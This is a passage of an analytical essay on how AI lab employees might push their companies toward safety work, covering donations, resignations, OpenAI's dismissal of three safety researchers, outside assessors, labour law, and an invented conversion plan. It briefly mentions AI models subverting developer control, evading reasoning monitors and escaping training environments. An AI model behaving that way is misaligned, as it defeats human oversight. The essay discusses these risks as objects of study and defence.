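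Some employees were pleased. But Transformer found that Lehane had advised on setting up the group. It also found that the head of an affiliated organisation had named OpenAI as one of his four funders and written that "the corporate funders all have a say". OpenAI and Leading the Future both denied that the company had given any money. The head of the affiliated organisation may have been treating Brockman's money as OpenAI's, the same confusion that employees had complained about.

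*OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that by mid-July seven employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports candidates who favour tighter safety rules. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave $200,000 of this and another $200,000 to a group supporting Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Bores narrowly lost, even though groups that favoured safeguards spent more than twice as much on the race as Leading the Future did.

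By the end of June, Guardrails Alliance had raised about $742,000, roughly 1 percent of what Leading the Future's main group had taken in. The donations probably mattered more as news than as money, because reporters could write that OpenAI's own safety researchers were funding a campaign against its president. Sneha Revanur, who runs the AI policy group Encode, saw them as a good sign because the donors evidently felt able to oppose their leaders openly.

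On 30 September the New York Times reported that Brockman would not give the second $25 million. In June he had told colleagues on Slack that he had "no plans to donate more at this time" and felt terrible that the group had become "so much of a distraction for people here" (Yildirim 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, quoting the Times report).

### Did employees make Brockman stop?

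Brockman's June message is better evidence of staff influence than exists for most campaigns, because he wrote it inside the company and gave the effect on colleagues as a reason. The staff donations became public in July, and in September about a hundred Democratic campaign workers urged their party to reject the group's money. Neither event could have caused what he wrote, though both may have helped him keep to it.

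There are two reasons to be cautious about crediting employees with the decision. Brockman was writing to the people he wanted to calm down, so he had every reason to emphasise their feelings. The public was also turning against AI companies and their data centres, and the group's reputation was hurting OpenAI regardless of what its employees thought. Semafor credits employees in its headline with forcing him to back down, while Yildirim attributes the decision to a broader backlash. Most likely both contributed, and Brockman felt the public backlash through his colleagues.

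If the complaints did stop the second payment, they cost Leading the Future more than a hundred times what the seven employees gave to its rival. But this was one rich executive holding back, and no money moved to safety work.

The change over the Illinois bill is harder to attribute to staff. In the weeks after employees expressed their disappointment, OpenAI dropped its support for the liability shield and endorsed a much stronger bill, SB 315. But it had another reason to switch, because it wanted SB 315 and similar laws in New York and California to become the model for a federal law, which would spare it from following many different state rules. Staff may have made the switch quicker or more complete, but only OpenAI's internal discussions could show whether the company would have kept backing the first bill without their objections.

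Leading the Future's messaging moved in the same direction. An affiliate endorsed SB 315 after OpenAI had endorsed it and the bill had passed. The group itself endorsed the New York law that Bores had co-written, after spending millions of dollars to defeat him. OpenAI may have had more influence over the group than it admitted, or the group may have been adjusting to laws it could no longer stop.

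### Leaving to start a rival

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues the following year. They wanted to build advanced AI with more attention to safety. Dario Amodei later said in an interview that arguing with somebody else's vision was unproductive, and that it was better to leave with people you trust and carry out your own.

Leaving OpenAI to start Anthropic worked far better for the founders than drafting a plan for OpenAI would have. They raised $124 million in their first year and could divide it as they liked. By becoming managers, the Amodeis gained control over money, staff and compute. Very few employees could do the same today, because a new company would need billions of dollars to train the most capable models, and investors would expect a return.

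OpenAI lost some of its most safety-minded researchers in 2020 and gained a competitor, Anthropic. Critics argue that Anthropic sped up the race, and the company's own plans now depend on building models as powerful as anyone's. Supporters answer that a rival with higher standards can push the others to raise theirs. For example, Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Altman promised in September 2026 to give outside assessors deep access, after Anthropic had made the same promise. The researchers who left may therefore have influenced OpenAI more from outside, six years later, than they could have by staying, but they also helped create the competition that both companies now give as a reason not to slow down alone.

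### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 7 September 2026. He had no other company to join and made no demands of his managers. He wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". He thought that OpenAI's staff had not understood what was at stake for civilisation, and that Anthropic's staff had but were trapped in a race because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

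His resignation was unusual because senior colleagues who were staying publicly agreed with much of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10 percent. He said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried, and that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", Nolan reported.

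The public can learn more from these statements than from the resignation alone. A company can call a departing employee disgruntled or badly informed, but it can hardly say that about the head of its own alignment research, and Anthropic's critics could now quote him.

There is no sign that the resignation changed how Anthropic uses its people or chips. The company's managers already knew what Hubinger and Marks thought, and its chief executive had signed a statement on pacing in July. Coxon also gave up his place in the company's internal debates, which may be taken by someone who cares less. But in three years at two companies he had not, in his view, made either one responsible, so he may reasonably have thought he was giving up very little influence.

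The contrast with Kokotajlo is encouraging, because a former OpenAI employee who wrote such a post in early 2024 could have put very valuable shares at risk.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI had asked METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to train or use. According to the three researchers, she had also coined the term "pacing", which employees used in their July statement.

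OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information and broken "clear policies". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company also told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, but it did not publicly specify any of them.

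The researchers replied on 8 October with a letter to three of OpenAI's oversight bodies. They gave a different account of each case in Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*:

- Korbak had made every effort to follow the rules as they then stood, the researchers wrote. In a separate post on X, he said that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it fired him for the way he did it, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.
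- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department failed to do so. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable. He said that board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

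They also denied leaking information for a September article about OpenAI's Astra model, and argued that the article had damaged their work. They had heard rumours about a shared board memo, but said nobody at OpenAI had raised it with them.

The two accounts differ most on whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says they were, but the researchers wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that "internal policies were being developed in real time". Both accounts could be partly true if OpenAI had a clear general rule about confidential information but had never decided how it applied to an investigator who needed that information. In that case, Korbak might have broken the rule while doing his job well.

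Wang's case is the hardest to reconcile with OpenAI's description. If her account is complete, she reported her own mistake promptly, and dismissal was a very harsh response. Outsiders cannot tell whether it is complete because OpenAI has not published its evidence. Employers often keep such details private for legal reasons. OpenAI had just suffered serious security failures and had good reason to be strict about secrets, but it also had an obvious interest in controlling what METR learned.

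Whatever the reasons, the dismissals probably made other employees more careful. In a post that Forlini quotes, Korbak said a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building. Wang warned former colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next. The researchers ended their letter by reminding OpenAI that it "is nothing without its people", a slogan its staff had used in November 2023 to bring Altman back. No petition close to that scale followed the dismissals.

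### What OpenAI did about their recommendations

The researchers recommended that OpenAI keep its promise to place independent assessors inside the company, avoid developments that make models harder to monitor, and protect open discussion between its staff and outside safety groups.

OpenAI partly met the first. On 12 September, before the dismissals, Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the company's first agreements, with four organisations.

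| Assessor | What it will examine | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would detect it | Six staff for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within the access agreed |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December, unpaid |
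| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the pilot does not give Transluce access comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. OpenAI approves which Transluce staff take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which include the newest and potentially most dangerous ones.

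Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the four assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

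The assessors have some protection. Apollo can explain publicly how restrictions affected its conclusions, and OpenAI cannot remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and will report publicly which requests for access the company refused. The Superalignment team had much less protection when its requests for chips failed. But none of the four assessors is tasked with checking how OpenAI divides its staff or compute, so a promised share of either for safety work would still be hard to verify.

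The dismissed researchers deserve little credit for the programme. OpenAI had published its priorities and principles for outside assessors on 22 September, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), about a week before news of the dismissals. The company also presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, voluntary commitments that AI companies had signed with President Trump. At most, the letter made it more embarrassing for OpenAI to abandon METR or cancel the plan. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify giving assessors "much more limited access and scope". The access was narrower than Altman had promised, but the September principles already gave the company time to fix problems before assessors published them, so OpenAI may have intended such limits from the start.

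On the second recommendation, OpenAI has agreed to testing but not, as far as is publicly known, to a limit. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors read it for signs of bad intentions. The researchers wrote that this monitoring was becoming less reliable and asked frontier companies not to proceed with anything that would make it worse. Apollo will test whether reasoning about subversion would be detectable. A bad result would be useful evidence for employees who want to change how OpenAI trains its models, but the announced terms do not require the company to act on it.

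OpenAI has done least about the researchers' third request, which was to reaffirm publicly that staff could raise concerns inside and outside the company, and to set out how they may work with outside safety groups. The November agreements contain rules for conversations between employees and assessors, so some staff now have a clearer idea of what they may do. But under Apollo's terms, an employee who isn't on the approved list cannot discuss a problem in any depth with the assessors until OpenAI knows about the conversation.

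## Who has the legal right to decide what a company works on

If 600 researchers at a frontier AI developer signed a demand that it move a tenth of its compute to safety work, American, British and German law would all leave the decision to the company. The three countries' laws differ on whether managers could fire people for making the demand and whether managers would have to discuss it.

### The United States

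The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together for their "mutual aid or protection", even if they have no union. In 1962 the Supreme Court ruled that it protected seven machinists in Baltimore who walked out because their workshop was bitterly cold. A joint letter complaining that the safety team is overworked would probably be protected too. A letter about the danger of AI to the public might not be, because the Court held in *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978) that a cause can be too remote from employees' own interests at work.

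Criticising the product in public is riskier still. During a contract dispute in 1949, technicians at a television station in Charlotte, North Carolina, handed out leaflets that attacked its programmes as second-rate and didn't mention the dispute. The station fired ten of them, and in 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissals on grounds of disloyalty. Researchers who call their employer's model dangerous without connecting this to their own working conditions could likewise lose legal protection against dismissal. Employees who keep working but refuse some of their tasks generally lose this protection too.

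If the researchers elected a union, the company would have to bargain with it, but only about certain subjects. The Supreme Court separated mandatory subjects from optional ones in *NLRB v. Wooster Division of Borg-Warner* (1958), after an employer refused to sign any contract unless the union agreed to let employees vote on the company's last offer before a strike. Both sides must bargain over wages, hours and other terms of employment. Either side may raise another lawful subject, but it can't make agreement on that subject a condition of signing the contract. If compute is an optional subject, the union can ask for a tenth of it and the company can decline to discuss the request.

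*First National Maintenance Corp. v. NLRB* (1981) makes it very likely that AI developers don't have to bargain with a union over how they allocate compute. The company cleaned nursing homes, and it dismissed about 35 workers when it ended a contract with a Brooklyn home over a fee dispute. The workers' union wanted to bargain over that decision, but the Supreme Court ruled that the company only had to bargain over its effects, such as severance pay. The Court saw even less reason to require bargaining over product design and financing, which affect jobs only indirectly, and dividing chips between training and safety research looks similar. A union could insist on discussing who moves to the new work and at what pay, but only after managers had decided to move people.

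Many of the most senior signers would have no protection in any case. In *NLRB v. Bell Aerospace* (1974), the Supreme Court held that the National Labor Relations Act excludes managerial employees, meaning people who make and carry out the employer's policies. The case concerned buyers at an aerospace plant who wanted to join a union, and the Court sent it back for the labour board to decide whether they were managerial employees. The Act also excludes supervisors, who use their own judgement to assign work, hire or discipline. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is probably a supervisor. A research engineer isn't a manager just because she chooses her own experiments, but she may become one if she joins the committee that divides chips between teams. The people who could draft the most credible compute plan therefore often have the least legal protection against being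 fired for it.

Few American technology workers have tested any of this. Only 3.7 percent of workers in computer and mathematical jobs belong to unions, compared with about 10 percent in other jobs, according to Steinhorn.

### Britain and the union drive at Google DeepMind

A strike in Britain is usually a breach of contract, and the employer can sue the union that called it unless the strike concerns a "trade dispute". The *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992* defines this as a dispute between workers and their employer that relates "wholly or mainly" to certain listed matters. These include terms of employment, the allocation of work and union recognition, but not investment or the choice of products.

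Workers can sometimes turn an objection to a product into a dispute about their own duties. In 1977, union members at the BBC threatened not to transmit the Cup Final to a satellite because viewers in apartheid South Africa could have received it. In *British Broadcasting Corporation v Hearn*, the Court of Appeal did not accept this as a trade dispute, but Lord Denning suggested that it might have become one if the union had first asked for a contract clause excusing its members from such broadcasts and the BBC had refused.

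A later case helps employees more. Teachers had refused to teach a disruptive pupil whom an appeal panel had returned to their school, and the employer argued that a trade dispute had to be about general rules, not a single instruction. The House of Lords disagreed. According to *P v NASUWT*, a summary by Thompsons, a law firm that acts for unions, Lord Hoffmann said that a dispute about what workers have to do is about their terms of employment.

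Unions are still limited by the British rule that a trade dispute must be mainly about matters such as jobs, pay or working conditions. In 1983 engineers at British Telecom refused to connect a new private rival, Mercury, to the telephone network. They feared for their jobs, but the Court of Appeal found that they were mainly campaigning against the government's plans for the industry, so their action did not qualify as a trade dispute.

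DeepMind staff in London who went on strike for a tenth of compute would probably lose in court for the same reason. Their case would be harder still because they work for a British subsidiary, while executives in California control the chips. The Act covers disputes about events abroad only if the outcome is likely to affect the British strikers' own duties, pay or other listed matters. A demand that no researcher should have to work on a model that has failed its safety tests would have a much better chance, since it concerns the researchers' own duties.

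The staff's demands are closer to the second kind. They want the right to refuse projects and an independent ethics oversight body, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). The union drive grew out of anger that Google had abandoned its weapons pledge.

The Central Arbitration Committee is the public body that can order an employer to recognise a union. Its *CAC Outcome* (2025) records an application by the Communication Workers Union and Unite concerning Google UK as a whole. In May 2026 the two unions tried again for DeepMind alone, after 98 percent of the Communication Workers Union's members there who voted had backed the request. Fortune (2026) noted that this was not a vote of DeepMind's staff in general, and that neither DeepMind nor Google UK had a recognised union.

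According to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026), Google offered talks through Acas, the state conciliation service, which meant the unions had to wait 20 working days, or longer if both sides agreed, before going to the committee. The unions applied in November, and by 1 December staff expected to vote soon.

New rules have made that vote easier to win. Until April 2026, a union needed a majority of the votes and the support of at least 40 percent of the whole group, or 480 of 1,200 people. Now it needs only a majority of those who vote, according to the Central Arbitration Committee's *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026), so if 500 people vote, 251 are enough. The organisers still hope that more than half the group will vote, and a high turnout would help them because Google could easily dismiss the demands of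 251 people as a minority view.

Another new law gives unions a right to enter workplaces. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google has agreed to let a third union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices, including King's Cross in London.

The Central Arbitration Committee can order an employer to bargain with a union only over pay, hours and holidays, so winning the ballot would not give staff a right to bargain over compute. Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* asks for bargaining on the same three subjects. DeepMind's managers could still agree to discuss more. Staff could press for that through a recognised union, which could lawfully call a strike over pay if enough members voted for one.

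### Germany

German employees can make their employer respond to a conversion plan. Under section 92a of the Works Constitution Act, a works council may propose ways to protect or create jobs, including changes to "the production and investment plan". The employer must discuss the proposals and give reasons for rejecting them, in writing if the workplace has more than 100 employees. Parliament added the section in 2001, too late to help the alternative-production groups of the 1980s, whose employers could refuse to meet them.

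A researcher in a Munich office with 400 staff could start the process with 20 supporters. Any employee can suggest a topic to the works council, which must put it on its agenda within two months if 5 percent of the workforce support it. The council would have to present the tenth of compute as an employment measure, perhaps by arguing that a larger monitoring team would secure jobs in Munich as AI takes over routine coding. The company would have to discuss this and explain any refusal, but it could carry on as before.

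The council has stronger powers over other subjects. If it cannot agree with the employer on working hours or on software that monitors staff, a conciliation committee makes a binding decision. Managers usually need the council's consent to transfer an employee to different work for more than a month, although the council can refuse only on grounds listed in the law. Managers would therefore need its consent to move forty engineers to safety testing, but the council could not force managers to move them.

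Employees could also learn more about spending than outsiders do. A company with more than 100 permanent employees must have a finance committee, whose members are entitled to information about production and investment programmes unless disclosure would endanger business secrets. Members must keep any business secrets they learn confidential. They might learn little about compute, because the American parent company would probably buy the chips.

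Haipeter, Röhrig and colleagues (2015) found in *Das Initiativrecht nach § 92a BetrVG zur Beschäftigungssicherung* that works councils' use of section 92a varied with firm size and industry, and depended heavily on the individuals involved. Unions and consultants who advised works councils seldom emphasized it. Haipeter and colleagues also found that councils using it successfully had usually drawn on the workforce as experts on their own jobs. The Lucas stewards did much the same with their questionnaire.

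Most German workplaces could not use the section because they had no works council. In 2022, only about 8 percent of those large enough to elect one had one. Employees of companies with more than 2,000 staff in Germany have a more powerful right, to elect half of the supervisory board. The shareholders' side can still win a tied vote, and none of the leading AI developers has its headquarters in Germany.

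### Whistleblowers and what they may report

Employees who can't bargain over compute may still be able to report a danger. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits frontier AI developers from punishing certain employees for reporting if they have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the Act. A catastrophic risk means roughly that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on what they are doing about the report.

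SB 53's whistleblower protection applies only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, their own superiors or colleagues with the power to investigate. That list does not include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR, so the law might not have helped the safety researcher whom OpenAI dismissed after he had worked with METR. Other engineers can use California's general whistleblower law, but only to report what they reasonably believe is illegal.

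None of this covers a disagreement about priorities, such as a researcher's view that 3 percent of compute is recklessly little for safety work. To be covered, she would have to connect that view to a specific danger, for example by showing that the monitoring team had no chips left to check a model that was trying to escape.

SB 53 offers employees one indirect route. Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. If a company committed a tenth of its compute in its framework, missing that target would break the law, and safety staff could report it. OpenAI's Superalignment team had no such right when it did not receive the 20 percent of compute it had been promised. But a developer can amend its framework if it publishes the change with a justification, so managers who could not meet the target could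 probably drop it.

In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would protect contractors as well as employees, cover reports of security weaknesses that could let foreigners steal AI technology, and prevent employment contracts from waiving these rights. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill, and if it is still pending when the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The bill would also protect someone who reported that a company was failing to respond to a substantial and specific danger. That might help a researcher who had evidence of such a danger, but it would not give the researcher a right to a larger budget.

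British law protects workers who report a danger to anyone's health or safety through the proper channels, and it overrides contract terms that forbid such reports. It does not protect every criticism. When Sofia Liguori resigned from DeepMind, she published an employment agreement that barred researchers from speaking negatively about the company for life. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is now looking to amend those clauses in existing contracts. For supporters of a compute plan, that change could matter more than the whistleblower rules, because they would mostly be arguing that their employer has bad priorities.

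### How staff could reach the people in control

OpenAI's non-profit foundation received about 26 percent of the company when it restructured in October 2025. More importantly, the foundation gained the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Its safety and security committee can require the company to hold back a model. However, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board at the time, so most of the people supervising management already worked with it.

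Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust separates the two roles more clearly. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, choose their own successors, and can elect a majority of the board. In the arrangement Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent. The trustees do not manage the company, so even if they elected directors who cared about safety, they would have no direct say over how the company used its chips next quarter.

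Employees do not elect anyone to either body. They can write to the members, as the three researchers dismissed by OpenAI did, and a director who hears from 600 researchers may well start asking questions, but the director doesn't have to reply. This route is less direct at Google DeepMind, since Alphabet's founders control the election of Alphabet's board.

Staff who own shares might also be able to sue. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. In Delaware, shareholders in a listed public benefit corporation can sue over that balance if together they own $2 million of its stock, which a few dozen long-serving researchers could easily hold once the companies are listed. They would almost certainly lose a case about how a company allocates compute, because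 judges accept an informed decision by directors with no personal interest in it unless no sensible person would have made it.

### Agreeing to slow down together

A company can give a tenth of its own compute to safety work without breaking antitrust law. But if three rivals agreed to do so, a customer could argue that they had conspired to supply less AI. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to limit output is a standard example.

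Good intentions do not excuse such an agreement. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI developers likewise could not defend an agreement just by arguing that competition in AI was too dangerous. They could make a more detailed case about safety than the engineers did, and an agreement to share testing methods would be much easier to defend than a joint limit on training.

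In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement through their public support for slowing AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The subscribers will need more evidence than speeches, because companies may hold the same opinion without having agreed to anything. Even a weak case could make company lawyers nervous about joint talks, and Dario Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to hold them.

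Antitrust law gives employees more freedom than their employers to act together across companies. Workers at several companies can usually strike together over pay or conditions, because Congress exempted ordinary union activity. They lose that exemption if they help the companies collude, and it might not cover a dispute about compute, for the same reason that managers need not bargain over compute. Antitrust law also generally allows anyone, including a group of rival companies, to ask the government to act. *Pacing the Frontier* therefore carried little legal risk in itself, even though executives from competing firms signed it.

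### Should employees decide?

The argument for giving employees a say begins with what they know. Liguori told Steinhorn that regulating AI can't succeed unless workers have the power to speak, because they see the technology develop before anyone else does. This is a good reason to listen to them and to protect them when they talk to regulators, but a weaker reason to let them decide. A researcher may know better than any director how often a monitoring system fails, but the right share of compute also depends on the company's debts, its rivals' plans, and how much risk the public should accept, on which researchers have no special expertise.

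Conscience supports a right to refuse work, which is narrower than a right to redirect the company. An engineer who won't work on autonomous weapons mostly limits her own work, and a large company can usually reassign her. A vote to move a tenth of the company's compute to other work would also bind the colleagues who voted against it, some of whom may sincerely believe that faster progress will save lives.

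Owners can reply that it's their money. Milton Friedman argued in a 1970 essay that an executive who spends shareholders' money on a social cause is in effect taxing them without having been elected, and the same would be true of employees who redirected that money. His argument is less persuasive at OpenAI and Anthropic than at an ordinary company, because their investors bought shares in businesses whose legal purpose was never only profit. Many employees are also investors, which gives them a stake in the consequences but also a reason to prefer fast growth.

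The political scientist Robert Dahl made the best-known case for the other side in *A Preface to Economic Democracy* (1985). He argued that if people are entitled to govern the state whose laws they must obey, they are also entitled to govern the firm whose rules they must obey. This is a strong argument for giving staff a say over working hours or dismissals, but it is much less helpful to researchers who want to control compute. The people most affected by a dangerous model are mostly outside the company, so by Dahl's reasoning they have a better claim to decide than the staff do.

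Executives are no more accountable to the public than researchers are, so researchers' lack of accountability does not justify leaving the decision with executives. It does count against giving staff a general right to decide, because that right would apply whatever the staff wanted. OpenAI's history also counts against it, since in November 2023 nearly all of the company's staff wanted to overrule a board that existed to put the mission before profit. Supporters of safety work who want employees to decide how compute is allocated would have to accept a vote to cut the compute for safety work.

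Employees have a better claim to propose a plan, see the figures they need to write it, and get a reasoned answer. They should also be able to refuse work they think is wrong and tell a regulator about a danger without losing their jobs. These rights would leave the decision with directors, whom governments can regulate, and make it much harder for directors to say nobody warned them.

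## What would give a conversion plan by AI staff a chance

American, British and German law all let an AI developer refuse a conversion plan, so staff would have to give managers a reason to accept one. The model plan below is for an invented company, Wexford AI, and every figure about Wexford in this section is invented.

### A model plan

Wexford has 900 researchers and engineers, 60 of whom do safety work. It spends $2 billion a year on 100,000 chips for research, about half of what Anthropic is thought to have spent on research compute in 2025. Its next model is nine months away.

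The drafters start with a questionnaire, as the Lucas stewards did. They ask colleagues what skills they have, what they are working on now, and which of those tasks could stop. They compile the 500 replies into an inventory of skills and equipment. About 120 people build the simulated tasks Wexford uses to train its models, and could build tests for sabotage instead. Another 40 maintain the training environments, so they know how an AI agent might escape from one. Wexford also has two million records of its agents' past work, which nobody has searched for signs of trouble.

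The drafters then propose four projects.

| Project (all figures invented) | Staff moved | Chips moved | Main beneficiaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor every AI agent that works inside the company | 20 | 4,000 | Customers, and firms whose systems an agent might attack |
| Test new models for sabotage and deception before staff use them | 25 | 3,000 | Staff and customers |
| Protect models from theft and keep them inside their training environments | 20 | 500 | Wexford, and people a stolen model could harm |
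| Study how to supervise models more capable than their developers | 25 | 2,500 | Mostly the public, some years from now |
| Total | 90 | 10,000 | |

Staff move in three groups over three months, starting with the monitoring team because its work needs the least new research. They keep their pay and seniority. Each team leader lists the tasks that will stop. Every month the company tells staff how many chip-hours each project used, and after a year both sides review the plan.

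| Use of research chips (all figures invented) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Next model | 60,000 | 54,000 |
| Research for later models | 35,000 | 31,000 |
| Safety work | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 100,000 |

The next model still needs 540,000 chip-months of work (a chip-month is one chip running for a month). That takes nine months with 60,000 chips and ten with 54,000, so the plan delays the model by one month. Moving the chips gradually would shorten the delay slightly. Losing experienced people from the model team could lengthen it, and so could a test that found a serious fault.

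Some safety researchers would think this far too little. *AI safety has 12 months left* summarises Marius Hobbhahn's minimum plan, in which a developer uses its best models overwhelmingly for alignment and security research and accepts months of delay. If Wexford took 30,000 chips from its next model for this work, the model would need 18 months instead of nine. The drafters are asking for much less because they want managers to agree, but their plan may leave most of the danger in place.

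The sums at a real company would also be much larger. Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute, according to Forlini (2026). A tenth of that would be nearly $57 billion, though this would include spending on chips that serve customers.

### When managers should say yes

Managers who care only about the company's interests should accept a plan if

benefit + (chance × loss) > cost.

The benefit is what the safety work is worth to the company itself. The loss is the harm staff could do by resigning, refusing work or campaigning if managers rejected the plan, and the chance is how likely managers think staff are to do so. The cost includes any delay and the value managers place on keeping such decisions to themselves.

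At Wexford, the plan's benefit is $120 million a year. It lowers the yearly chance of a $2 billion accident from 10 to 6 percent, which is worth $80 million, and brings in $40 million from customers who want better monitoring. The cost is $240 million: $150 million in profit lost to the delay, $80 million for the 4,000 chips taken from later models, and $10 million for retraining. Adding rent on the other 6,000 chips would be double counting, because the profit lost to the delay already includes what Wexford gives up by moving them.

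That leaves a gap of $120 million. Sixty researchers say they will resign if managers refuse. Losing all of them would cost Wexford $400 million in delays and recruitment. Managers should therefore agree if they put the chance of that happening above 30 percent, because the expected loss from resignations would then exceed the gap.

In practice, some of the sixty would probably leave and others would stay. Suppose managers see a 10 percent chance that all of them leave and a 40 percent chance that only fifteen do, with the loss of fifteen costing $100 million. The expected loss is then $80 million, and Wexford refuses even though it sees a 50 percent chance of resignations. To make their threat credible, staff need to show that they will act together.

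Staff can also look for a cheaper way to do the same work. If Wexford could rent 10,000 extra chips for $200 million, it would avoid the delay, and the plan would cost $210 million, including retraining. Managers would then need to see only a 22.5 percent chance of mass resignation. But this depends on somebody having chips to rent.

The condition is a simplification, since some executives want safety work for its own sake and would accept a plan that loses money. Others might refuse a profitable plan because they expect another demand the next year.

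#### Lucas

Lucas's managers saw little benefit in the stewards' products and valued control highly. They also wanted fewer workers, so resignations at a plant they meant to close would have saved them redundancy pay. Suppose, again with invented figures, that they put the plan's benefit at £1 million and its cost at £5 million. A strike that cost the company nothing would not have narrowed the £4 million gap, even if managers had been certain it would happen.

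The government could have closed that gap by offering its £8 million for the reorganisation only if Lucas made one or two products from the plan. Lucas should have agreed if it thought ministers were more likely than not to withhold the money otherwise.

#### AI researchers

AI researchers can do more damage by leaving because their skills are scarce. In Brookings' *Researchers United*, a venture capitalist reports a technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. That number had grown by early 2025, when the venture capitalist was writing. Pay is better evidence of scarcity than this guess, and he puts standout researchers' packages at $5 million a year or more.

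Researchers can also find work elsewhere. Fortune (2026) described a series of departures by well-known people at Google DeepMind, some to OpenAI and Anthropic and others to start companies, including the reinforcement learning expert David Silver. A researcher with an offer from a rival gives up little by resigning, which makes a threat to resign easier to believe. But nothing suggests that most of these people left over safety, so while their departures are good evidence of the loss researchers could impose, they give little reason to think researchers would resign over a conversion plan.

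Brookings also concedes that leaders control the budgets and that other people, often with similar ideas, replace those who resign. A threat to resign is therefore more useful before anyone carries it out.

### What would change the calculation

The table changes one thing about Wexford at a time.

| Situation (all figures invented, in millions of dollars) | Benefit | Loss staff can impose | Cost | Chance managers must see |
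|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 120 | 400 | 240 | 30% |
| AI can do half of the sixty researchers' work | 120 | 200 | 240 | 60% |
| Wexford is about to sell shares to the public | 120 | 600 | 240 | 20% |
| A rival makes each month of delay twice as expensive | 120 | 400 | 390 | 68% |
| A bank will pay for better monitoring | 270 | 400 | 240 | None |
| A military customer objects to the safeguards | 20 | 400 | 240 | 55% |

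#### AI that does more of the research

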